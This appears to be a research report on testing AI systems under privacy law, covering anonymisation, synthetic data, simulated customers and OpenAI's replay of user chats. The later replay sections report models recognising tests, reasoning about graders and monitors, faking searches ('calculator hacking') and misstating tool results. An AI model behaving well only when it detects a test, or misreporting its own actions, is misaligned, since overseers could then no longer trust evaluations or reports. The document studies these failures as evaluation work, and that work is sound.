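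Hospital notes that meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard may still reveal who the patient is. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that the standard suits tables with fixed categories, because it removes explicit identifiers but ignores how the remaining details correlate with identity. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes models that try to fill in redacted text, and suggests that developers run them before release to see which documents are still risky.

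### When masked data stop being personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Under recital 26, information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology. The risk need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted for consultation on 7 July, set out three criteria. Aisha Rahman's record could fail each of them even without her name:

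- No record isolation: the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person. She may be the only customer over 90 in Norbrook.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record to another source about the same person. The vet's website may give his surname.
- No inference: nobody can deduce something specific and meaningful about one person from the data. A neighbour who works out that the record is hers learns that she has been in hospital.

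Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the firm must then analyse whether anyone could single a person out.

The rule on mixed datasets is especially important for free text. If the firm can still identify some people and does not handle their records separately, it must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data. This rule would almost certainly cover a test set of 1,250 chats in which about 120 still contain an identifier. The EDPB also warns controllers not to publicly describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

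If a firm keeps the original records and can match them to a masked copy, its engineers are still handling personal data when they use the copy. Whether the copy is also personal data for an outsider who receives only that copy was less clear until the CJEU ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) on 4 September 2025.

### The shareholders' comments

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without first telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. The EU's General Court annulled the supervisor's decision, and the supervisor appealed.

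The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), a press release, summarises three holdings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, because it expresses that person's thinking. A customer's complaint would presumably qualify too.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them.
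- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The second holding applies only if the recipient is not in a position to lift the pseudonymisation (paragraph 77), according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025). The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court without finally deciding whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The court was applying the separate regulation that binds EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR, and the EDPB relies on the ruling in its GDPR guidance.

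### Sending masked data to an outside tester

The ruling is less helpful in the most common arrangement, in which a contractor tests on the firm's instructions. In the EDPB's view, anyone who processes data on a controller's behalf must assess from the controller's position whether the data are personal. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. The telecoms firm therefore needs a processor contract with the company that grades its masked chats. This reading prevents controllers from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing.

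An independent recipient of records without identifying details may judge for itself whether it could identify anyone. The EDPB's example is a research institute that receives such records about patients from a hospital, sets its own purposes and never returns the data. If the institute couldn't identify anyone, the records are anonymous for the institute but still personal for the hospital, which needs a legal ground for sharing them and has to tell patients about the recipient.

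A supplier that wants to test its own product on a client's calls might use this reasoning to argue that masked transcripts are anonymous in its hands. The argument is stronger when the supplier is more independent, but the client's disclosure then serves the supplier's purpose, which makes it harder to justify under the compatibility test. If the supplier might pass the transcripts to a company that could identify the callers, the EDPB treats them as personal data for both companies.

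The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), which predate the ruling, take the stricter view that coded data are still personal if someone could reasonably reconnect them to a person, even if the data's holder doesn't have the key. The board held an event on 12 December 2025 to gather views after the ruling (Steenbruggen, 2026, *EDPB Reconsiders Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation After SRB*). Under either reading, the safest course for a tester is to treat coded chats as personal data and use the codes to reduce risk.

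### Whether access controls and contracts make up the difference

Developers can fairly reply that the re-identification studies assume conditions a well-run test does not allow. Lermen and colleagues' model had the text, web access and nobody to stop it. A contractor's analyst who reads masked chats in a locked environment, with outbound connections blocked and every access logged, would find it much harder to search this way. HIPAA's Expert Determination standard already takes the recipient's circumstances into account.

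The EDPB accepts much of this. If security controls properly restrict access to a dataset, only the means of identification available to authorised users count as reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, so it also takes legal bans on identifying people into account, unless there is evidence that those involved would ignore them. But it doesn't treat a promise in a contract as a legal ban. Contracts can only supplement technical measures, and neither is enough to treat data as anonymous without examining what the people with access could do. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper, so a sound assessment may be out of date by next year.

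A firm can't assume, without checking, that a contract clause will be obeyed. Fortum's contractor, for example, broke a promise to pseudonymise customer records. Contracts against re-identification are still worth having, because they tell staff what they may not do and give the firm a remedy.

Redaction and access controls work best together because they fail in different ways. If an intruder gets past the controls, redaction limits what they can find. If 1,250 chats contain ten identifiers each, the unredacted set would expose 12,500 identifiers, while a set redacted at 99 per cent recall would expose about 125. The people those 125 identifiers belong to could still be harmed, so the firm should have someone read the redacted chats inside the locked environment and discard any that still point to a particular person.

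## Synthetic data as a replacement for real records

A redacted chat is still something a real customer wrote. Synthetic data could give a firm a test set with no real person's records in it, which is why regulators want testers to consider it first. But synthetic records may still reveal who was in the real data, and tests on them may give wrong results.

### Three ways to make synthetic records

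Programmers can write the rules for synthetic data by hand, for example that 7 per cent of customers are over 80 and that older customers phone more often. Software then generates as many invented customers as the test needs. Health researchers do this in great detail. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) uses a cohort of 50,000 invented Australian adults called PRIME-CVD. Its makers drew a diagram of how factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure affect one another, and took the strength of each link from published statistics. *SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) offers a tool that adds patients with a rare disease and lets the researcher set how much they differ from ordinary patients. Neither the cohort nor the tool uses real people's records, so the GDPR does not apply to generating the data.

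A firm can also fit a generator to real records. The simplest generators count how often each value occurs in each column and draw every column separately. Bayesian networks also learn how columns depend on one another. Neural generators include diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into plausible rows step by step. Fitting uses real records, so the GDPR (or, for an American hospital, HIPAA) applies to it as it would to a test copy. The benefit is that engineers handle the real records only once, in one secure environment, and the test environment receives only synthetic rows. Whether the GDPR covers those rows depends on whether they reveal anything about an identifiable person.

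Finally, a language model can generate records or simulate a user. If a tester types only "an elderly customer whom we billed twice after a hospital stay", the prompt contains no real customer's data. But if the tester pastes in real complaints as examples, or builds simulated customers from call transcripts as NatWest did, the GDPR applies to that step too.

### Working out who was in the source

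Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular person's record was in the source data. This can do harm even if the attacker learns nothing else. If the source was a list of patients at an addiction clinic, for example, the attacker learns that the person was a patient there.

*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020), an early and influential study, tests whether an attacker can tell if a particular person's record was used to produce a synthetic dataset. A data holder takes 999 real records and tosses a coin to decide whether to add the target's record or someone else's. The holder then fits a generator to the 1,000 records and publishes 1,000 synthetic ones. The attacker, who knows the target's details and the type of generator, has to guess whose record was added. The attacker first gathers similar records, fits many generators with and without the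 target's record, and trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart.

An attacker's advantage measures how well they can tell whether someone's record was in the original data. It is the rate at which they say the person was included when that is true, minus the rate at which they say so when it is false. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. In tests on Texas hospital records and US census data, five people picked at random had almost perfect protection, but outliers, such as patients with very high bills, were less well protected. Against one neural generator, the attacker's advantage on one Texas patient was above 0.995, so the synthetic table gave that patient almost no more protection than the original would have. The experiment shows that an average can hide a person with almost no protection. It doesn't show how many people are at risk, because the researchers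 tested only five outliers per dataset and chose them because they looked vulnerable.

Diffusion models have since become popular for generating synthetic tables. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to attack them. Each model was trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. An attack's score was the share of training records it correctly identified while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of other records, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The best score was 25 per cent with the synthetic table alone and 46 per cent with the generator as well. A firm that makes synthetic data should therefore keep the generator secure or delete it.

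The type of generator also affects how much leaks. In *FERMI* (2026), models that work directly on the table's values leaked considerably more than one that works on a compressed version. Shafieinejad and colleagues had found a similar pattern, but they warn that it may only reflect researchers having had less practice at attacking the compressed kind.

These scores can overstate the risk, because half of the contest's candidate records were members. At a score of 25 per cent, about five in seven of the records flagged as members were correctly identified. With the same error rates, an attacker who tested 10,000 records, only 100 of which were in the source, would correctly flag 25 and wrongly flag 990. So many false matches would protect most ordinary customers, but not the Texas outlier.

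### Why distance is a poor privacy check

These attacks take a lot of computation because the auditor has to fit generators again and again. Many firms use a faster check called distance to closest record. For each synthetic row, software finds the most similar real row in the source and measures the distance between them. The data pass if the synthetic rows are no closer to the source than a separate set of real records is.

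In *The DCR Delusion* (2025), Yao, Krčo and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older kinds of generator, and nearly all of them passed distance-based privacy tests. In one setup where every dataset passed, they ran an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the source data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the attack scored at least 0.8 on 54 of the 1,000 source records.

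The most exposed record in the census data shows why the distance check fails. It belonged to the only person whose country of origin was the Netherlands. When the source data included that person, 92 per cent of the synthetic datasets contained somebody from the Netherlands, and otherwise none did. Anyone who saw that value could therefore tell that the person had been included. The synthetic rows with that value differed from the real record in most other respects, so the distance between them looked large enough to be safe.

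Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, used the similarity check itself to recover source records. With access to a generator and its similarity scores, they reconstructed 78 to 100 per cent of the outliers in the source data.

The opposite complaint is that distance tests exaggerate the danger. According to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), copying a real row identifies nobody if, say, 250 people in the population share the same details. Both complaints can be right, since closeness to a real row is different from the risk of identifying a person. Passing a distance test is therefore weak evidence that synthetic data is anonymous. A firm that wants to make that claim should at least merge or remove values that only a handful of people in the source have. That would have protected the person from the Netherlands,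 though it won't catch every revealing combination of values.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Take two versions of the source, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that differ in one person's record. A method *M* satisfies the definition if, for every set *S* of possible outputs:

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

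The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one person's record can make any outcome at most 10.5 per cent more likely. An attack that wrongly identifies 10 per cent of non-members as members could then correctly identify at most about 11 per cent of members. At ε = 1 the limit is 27 per cent. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the formula guarantees almost no protection.

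A common way to meet the definition, which *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) sets out, is to add random noise to each statistic before the generator uses it. For a count, the noise is typically about 1/ε. Suppose a telecoms firm has one customer over 90 in the village of Norbrook and 4,000 customers under 40 in the nearest city. At ε = 0.1, the noise is about 10, which barely changes the count of 4,000 but hides the lone customer over 90. This protects her, but it also means no test on the synthetic data can show how the assistant treats people like her.

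Stadler and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost with synthetic data by training models to sort Texas patients into five levels of risk of death. With 1,000 source records, models trained on real data were right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for ordinary synthetic data and 62.0 per cent for differentially private synthetic data, even at ε = 10. Conventional anonymisation, which groups values and drops rare rows, did better than either, at 70.5 per cent. With 5,000 source records, accuracy with differentially private data rose to 68.4 per cent. A private generator therefore needs more people's records to protect each person without losing as much accuracy, which conflicts with data minimisation.

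Stronger privacy reduces accuracy more. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) compares six methods at ε = 1 and reports accuracies between 51 and 66 per cent, against an upper bound of 81.4 per cent. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some statistical generators keep the data more useful than most neural ones, but run more slowly.

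Flaws in the software can also break the privacy guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested two popular private generators at ε = 0.1 and found that two of the five Texas outliers had almost no protection. The programs had read the lists of categories and the highest and lowest values directly from the real data, a step the guarantee didn't cover. Taking the ranges from other data fixed this but reduced accuracy. With those ranges, even a generator with no privacy noise put the average accommodation charge above $218,000, when the true average was about $10,000.

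Some teams accept a large ε and test the resulting data. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes a release of health data from wearable devices and surveys at ε = 10, in which attacks on eight easily linked people largely failed. But the tests used only one type of attack, which relied on distance, the same signal that missed the person from the Netherlands.

### Scores and rankings on artificial records

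Synthetic records, whether or not they protect privacy, are useful for testing only if a system performs on them as it would on real ones. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) compared performance on the two in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*. They had seven language models extract details, such as tumour size, from 864 synthetic breast cancer cases and from 90 real reports in which experts had marked 6,651 details.

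The models found between 90.2 and 97.8 per cent of the details in synthetic cases, but between 61.8 and 87.7 per cent in real reports. The best model scored 10 points lower on real reports and the worst scored 28 points lower. A hospital that relied on the synthetic score would have expected the best model to miss about one detail in 45, when it missed one in eight. However, the seven models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the hospital would still have chosen the best model using the synthetic cases.

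*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) reports the same pattern for four AI systems that look for debris on roads in drone images. Google's Gemini came first on both real and synthetic images in every one of 10,000 statistical resamples, though the order of the other three was less stable. But all four systems scored lower and raised more false alarms on the synthetic images, whereas models scored higher on the synthetic cancer reports than on real ones. A firm therefore can't correct a synthetic score with a standard adjustment.

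Synthetic tests can also rank systems wrongly, especially when a language model writes the test for other language models. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) examines systems that search a collection of documents before answering. For each of four collections, it compares about 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o. The two sets mostly led to the same choice of search settings, but they often ranked the language models that write the answers differently, sometimes in reverse order. The human questions were usually vaguer, and every system did worse on them.

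GPT-4o's questions and model answers may have favoured systems that write as it does. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found the same bias in tests of search engines, where GPT-4 gave higher marks to systems that resembled it. Synthetic questions can also be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had language models write new versions of two reading tests. The new questions were often valid and cost far less than the originals, but they were easier for the models under test.

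### Whether a generator can stand in for a small group

The best evidence for synthetic test sets comes from intensive care. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, trained models on real patients' data to predict death or a long stay, then scored them on real and synthetic patients. With the best generator, the two scores differed by less than 0.014 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Across 32 patient groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity, a large synthetic sample estimated the model's accuracy better than a small real one in 72 to 84 per cent of the groups.

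This would be very valuable to a hospital with only 40 patients in a group, but the design favored the generator, which had been trained on the same patients the researchers then used to establish the true answer for each group. A hospital with only 40 such patients has no larger set to train on. Its generator would have to fill the gap with patterns from other patients, and if the model being tested fails on this group for a reason specific to it, those patterns will hide the failure.

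Kuo and colleagues fitted four kinds of generator to the PRIME-CVD cohort, and all four reproduced the overall distribution of each variable. They then built heart-risk models from the synthetic records and checked the predictions against the original cohort. The model from the best generator had an overall error of 0.05, as good as a model built from the original records. Within five bands of social disadvantage, however, its error ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the model built from the original records. Models from the other generators were mostly worse. A bank that has to show, under Article 4a of the AI Act, that synthetic data would not reveal a bias could cite this result.

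### Simulated customers and real ones

Tests of AI agents need someone to talk to the agent, and a language model is much cheaper than a person. In τ-bench, a common benchmark, a language model plays the customer while the agent handles customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and compared the results with those from 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

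The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with some. The simulated customers were too easy to serve. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's. Simulators tend to give the name, email address and order number at once, while people say they need help with a return and wait to be asked for the order number.

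The agent failed 36 per cent of the time with people and as little as 22 per cent with simulators, so a company that tests only with simulators could underestimate its failures by more than a third. *UserProxyBench* (2026) also reports that the agent's score hardly reveals the simulator's most common mistake. If a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, the agent passes without having to ask.

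Better instructions may not make simulated customers more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how people actually behave, some of its behavior improved, but it resembled people less overall. More capable models did not reliably produce more realistic customers either.

The errors are also uneven across customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 18 shop tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation missed the true success rate by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A company that tested only with simulators would therefore get less accurate results for the customers its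 agent served worse.

The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0 per cent with one Claude model and 75.9 per cent with a newer one, a difference as large as many of the improvements companies hope to detect.

The study's finding that simulation seemed to underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks deserves less weight. The agent failed these tasks every time with simulated customers but passed them 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. The researchers had picked those tasks because the agent failed all five trial runs, and some of the failures were probably bad luck, so the tasks would look easier in any second test.

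Both studies also used paid volunteers acting out a script. Someone who has really lost a parcel may be angrier and less organised, so the true gap could be larger. However, *MirrorBench* (2026) mentions earlier work in which simulators and people ranked assistants in much the same order, though only for maths tutoring and document writing.

### What artificial records leave out

Synthetic data is least reliable for rare cases, because a generator has few examples to learn from and privacy noise erases those few. If the generator does reproduce them faithfully, it exposes the people concerned, as happened to the person from the Netherlands. Rules avoid this problem because a researcher can use them to invent as many patients with a rare disease as the test needs, but only for diseases the researcher already knows about.

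Real records also contain mistakes, abbreviations and things that make no sense. Hart and Bergamaschi blame these for much of the drop in performance on real cancer reports. Language models tend to write internally consistent records. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, GPT, Claude and Gemini each produced records of patients recovering from a broken hip. In Claude's records, patients who received more rehabilitation recovered noticeably better, but the real records showed almost no such link. A model trained on Claude's records explained 63 per cent of the variation in recovery in those records, but did worse on real patients than predicting the average for everyone.

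Finally, synthetic data may not preserve how often things occur in real records. Even a generator trained on real records can get these frequencies wrong. The one in *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) matched the real rates of high blood pressure and depression but produced too few cases of diabetes. When a person or a language model invents the cases, the frequencies are whatever the author chose. If 5 per cent of a firm's invented chats mention a medical alarm, the failure rate across the chats depends on that 5 per cent, and inventing more chats will not correct it.

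### Norway's invented population

Frequencies hardly matter in tests of ordinary software, and Norway has built a national service for such tests. *Syntetisk Folkeregister*, from the tax administration Skatteetaten, describes a synthetic version of the population register, which Skatteetaten runs. The synthetic register contains a representative set of fictitious people and simulates the events and services of the real one, so any organisation that uses the register can test its connection.

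According to Skatteetaten's *Test & Production*, makers of VAT software must find their test users in Tenor, the search tool for the synthetic population. These fictitious people can also log in to the national identity service and the government's reporting portal, so a developer can follow one taxpayer from login to submitted return. The national health network uses the same population, and NHN's *test and test environment* describes another tool that combines it with registers of health staff and family doctors.

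A shared synthetic population lets organisations test systems that exchange data with each other. If the tax office and a software company each invented their own people, the company's test user would not exist in the tax office's system and the test could not continue. Norway's data-protection authority, which fined the sports confederation for testing on real members' data, gave the project its privacy-by-design prize, according to Digdir's *Gjev pris til Tenor testdatasøk*.

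### Which tests can do without real records

The evidence supports using synthetic data to debug software, move databases and check that systems connect. It also supports using synthetic data to trigger a failure that the tester can already describe, and to make a first comparison of systems that differ widely in quality.

The evidence does not support using synthetic records to estimate how often a system will fail in live use, to find faults that nobody has thought of, or to show that a small group gets equal treatment. Synthetic records are also a poor basis for choosing between two closely matched systems, especially if a model related to one of them wrote the test.

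Many projects need both kinds of test. Zhou and colleagues recommend first comparing agents broadly with simulators, then testing them with people on a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. A telecoms firm with eight candidate assistants could use simulated customers to reduce them to two, then run those two on its 1,250 real chats. It would still need the real chats for the final decision, but each chat would pass through two assistants instead of eight, so the firm and its suppliers would have far fewer copies to guard and delete.

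## Replaying past user conversations through a new model

A firm that reserves real chats for its final choice between assistants can replay them by cutting off an old conversation after one of the customer's messages and letting the new model write the next answer. OpenAI has started doing this before releasing new models and calls the method deployment simulation. In June 2026 it published a comparison of its forecasts with the failures it found after release. This comparison is the best available measurement of what private conversations add to a test, and it shows that some of the forecasts were far off.

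### One conversation in five steps

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare two mortgages, gets a table, and then asks which is cheaper over ten years. Williams and colleagues would process the conversation like this:

1. Software draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. If it draws the question about ten years, it keeps everything up to and including that question and deletes the rest.
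2. The unreleased model answers the question in a setting as close as possible to the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kind to its list, fixes the instructions for the model that grades the answers, and counts the failures. The failure rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

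The method tests one answer at a time. It can't show how the rest of the conversation would go, because the user's next message was a reply to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

OpenAI's team tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of harmful or banned content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The roughly 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4.

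The GPT-5.4 conversations took place after that model's release, so the team needed them mainly to check its forecasts. The team wanted to be able to rule out any new kind of misbehaviour affecting more than about 3 answers in 100,000. At that rate, 700,000 answers would contain about 20 instances, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten would be about 0.5 per cent. The team assumed its audit would notice any kind of misbehaviour that appeared ten times. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raises the risk of missing at least one to 5 per cent.

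The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, but the assumption behind that result is largely untested. The same audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is only one fault, and a fairly common one. In calculator hacking, the model does sums with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's practical limit at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

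### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its input comes from a test. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalls first seeing it arise unprompted in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remarked in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases that the scenario could be a test. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that during one phase of training its o3 model, such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of samples on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The rise occurred even though that phase included no alignment tests.

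Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched it for what OpenAI calls metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the answer.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed chats | Conventional tests |
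|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replay almost removes the problem on all three measures. The replayed rates are even lower than the real ones. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' online summary suggested this is because models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay.

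The conventional tests, however, were easy to recognize as tests. Many used exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. OpenAI notes that many of its usual tests already use real user messages and do not have this problem, so the benefit seems to come from real wording rather than sample size. A firm that only wants its assistant to behave naturally in a test could probably use a few hundred real chats.

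### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI compared replay with two alternatives. The first was its existing set of hard prompts, which are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. The second was to assume that each failure would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. Both alternatives also use customers' conversations, the first as prompts and the second to count failures, so the comparison doesn't show how replay compares with invented tests.

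The hard prompts cover nine kinds of banned content. Across three releases, one of these became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they triggered no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. Luck may have helped replay on extremist content, because its forecasts there were only about 1 to 2 per 100,000 answers, or a handful of conversations in a sample of 200,000.

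Predicting a failure's actual rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. To predict the direction, the team could compare replayed answers from the new model with replayed answers from the old one, so errors common to both tended to cancel out. Across 60 forecasts of rates, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. That is less impressive than it sounds because some failures affect 300 answers in 100,000 and others affect one, so any method that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will score well.

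The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but a few were off by much more. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
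| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor, which is the kind of warning a release team needs. However, it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. A team that compared the forecasts for calculator hacking and fabricated facts with the previous model's actual rates would have expected both behaviors to become less common, but both increased.

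Overall, replay predicted failure rates no better than assuming they would stay the same. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score, which measures how surprising the real counts were given each forecast, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-5.4 being similar to GPT-5.2 in many respects. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

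The researchers could sort failures into these two groups only after release. A developer deciding in advance doesn't know which rates will change, so the 8 out of 11 figure makes the method look better than it is. But a developer who assumes that nothing will change can never get a warning, and warnings are the main reason to test before release. Replay is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measurement, provided somebody checks each warning by other means.

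Replay also forecast rates more accurately than the hard prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of failure (p = 0.047), but this result is weaker than the p-value suggests. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, revised them on 20 April, after GPT-5.4 had come out, and first looked at the results the next day. It then found and corrected an error that had put the hard prompts at a disadvantage. Before the correction, replay had been more accurate for 8 of the 9. The researchers report all this and do not treat the final figure as confirmation.

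### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay itself. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference between its test software and the live software, and says it has since fixed this.

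Changes in what people ask caused smaller errors. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the service during those weeks. The team concluded that it should probably have used only the most recent chats. Using only recent chats also fits the GDPR's storage limitation rule, because it removes one reason for a developer in Europe to keep a long archive.

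All these releases belong to one family of models. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will ask it for new things, and old conversations won't contain those requests.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chatbot's answer depends mostly on the conversation, but a coding agent's next step also depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. Testers must recreate these for a replay, because an unreleased agent with access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

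OpenAI had a second model, GPT-5.4, make up the result of each command the agent issued. The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex, and let the newer GPT-5.5 take the final turn. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw one real ending and one simulated ending and had to pick the real one. At first the simulated ending fooled it only 11.6 per cent of the time. The team then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

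- the record of the original session;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time;
- a database of commands and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

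The 49.5 per cent figure has two weaknesses. The same model was both judge and simulator, so it may have missed patterns in its own output. The score also shows only that the invented results looked plausible, not that they were correct. The match between simulated and real misbehaviour rates is better evidence, although OpenAI describes the two as only just within the margin of error.

This realism required much more data. Replaying a chat requires only the chat, but replaying a coding session also required the code, other people's commands and a view into connected services. In employees' sessions, most of that material probably belonged to OpenAI, but in outside customers' sessions it would include their source code and any personal data in their files. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a separate Codex setting for whether this surrounding material may be used to help train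 models, and turning off the ordinary ChatGPT setting does not turn it off. Users who think they have opted out may therefore still be sharing this more revealing material.

### Whose conversations OpenAI replays

Outside the Codex experiment, OpenAI limited the intrusion in several ways. It used only chats from people whose settings allow this, and it excluded Temporary Chats, which do not appear in a user's history. It also excluded conversations from Enterprise accounts, Codex, its own employees and the API, through which other companies build on its models. Software removed account identifiers and identifying details before any test, and the company published only overall rates.

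These choices make the test less representative. People probably save their most delicate questions for Temporary Chats, so the replay may undercount failures that occur mainly there. The replay also left out chats with attached files, for technical reasons, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how the model handles a user's medical letter or payslip. Users who opt out protect their privacy, but OpenAI then tests the next model less thoroughly on conversations like theirs.

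Removing identifiers does not take the replays outside the GDPR, because OpenAI normally still holds the original conversations. Even if the software left an identifier in only one conversation in 1,000, about 1,300 of the 1.3 million would contain one. The researchers write that software removed identifiable information from the conversations used for testing, whereas OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) more cautiously promises steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in training data.

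### Default settings and what users expect

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland as the controller for people in the European Economic Area. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests, not consent, to improve its services and conduct research. That is sensible because the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and leaving it on could not count as consent.

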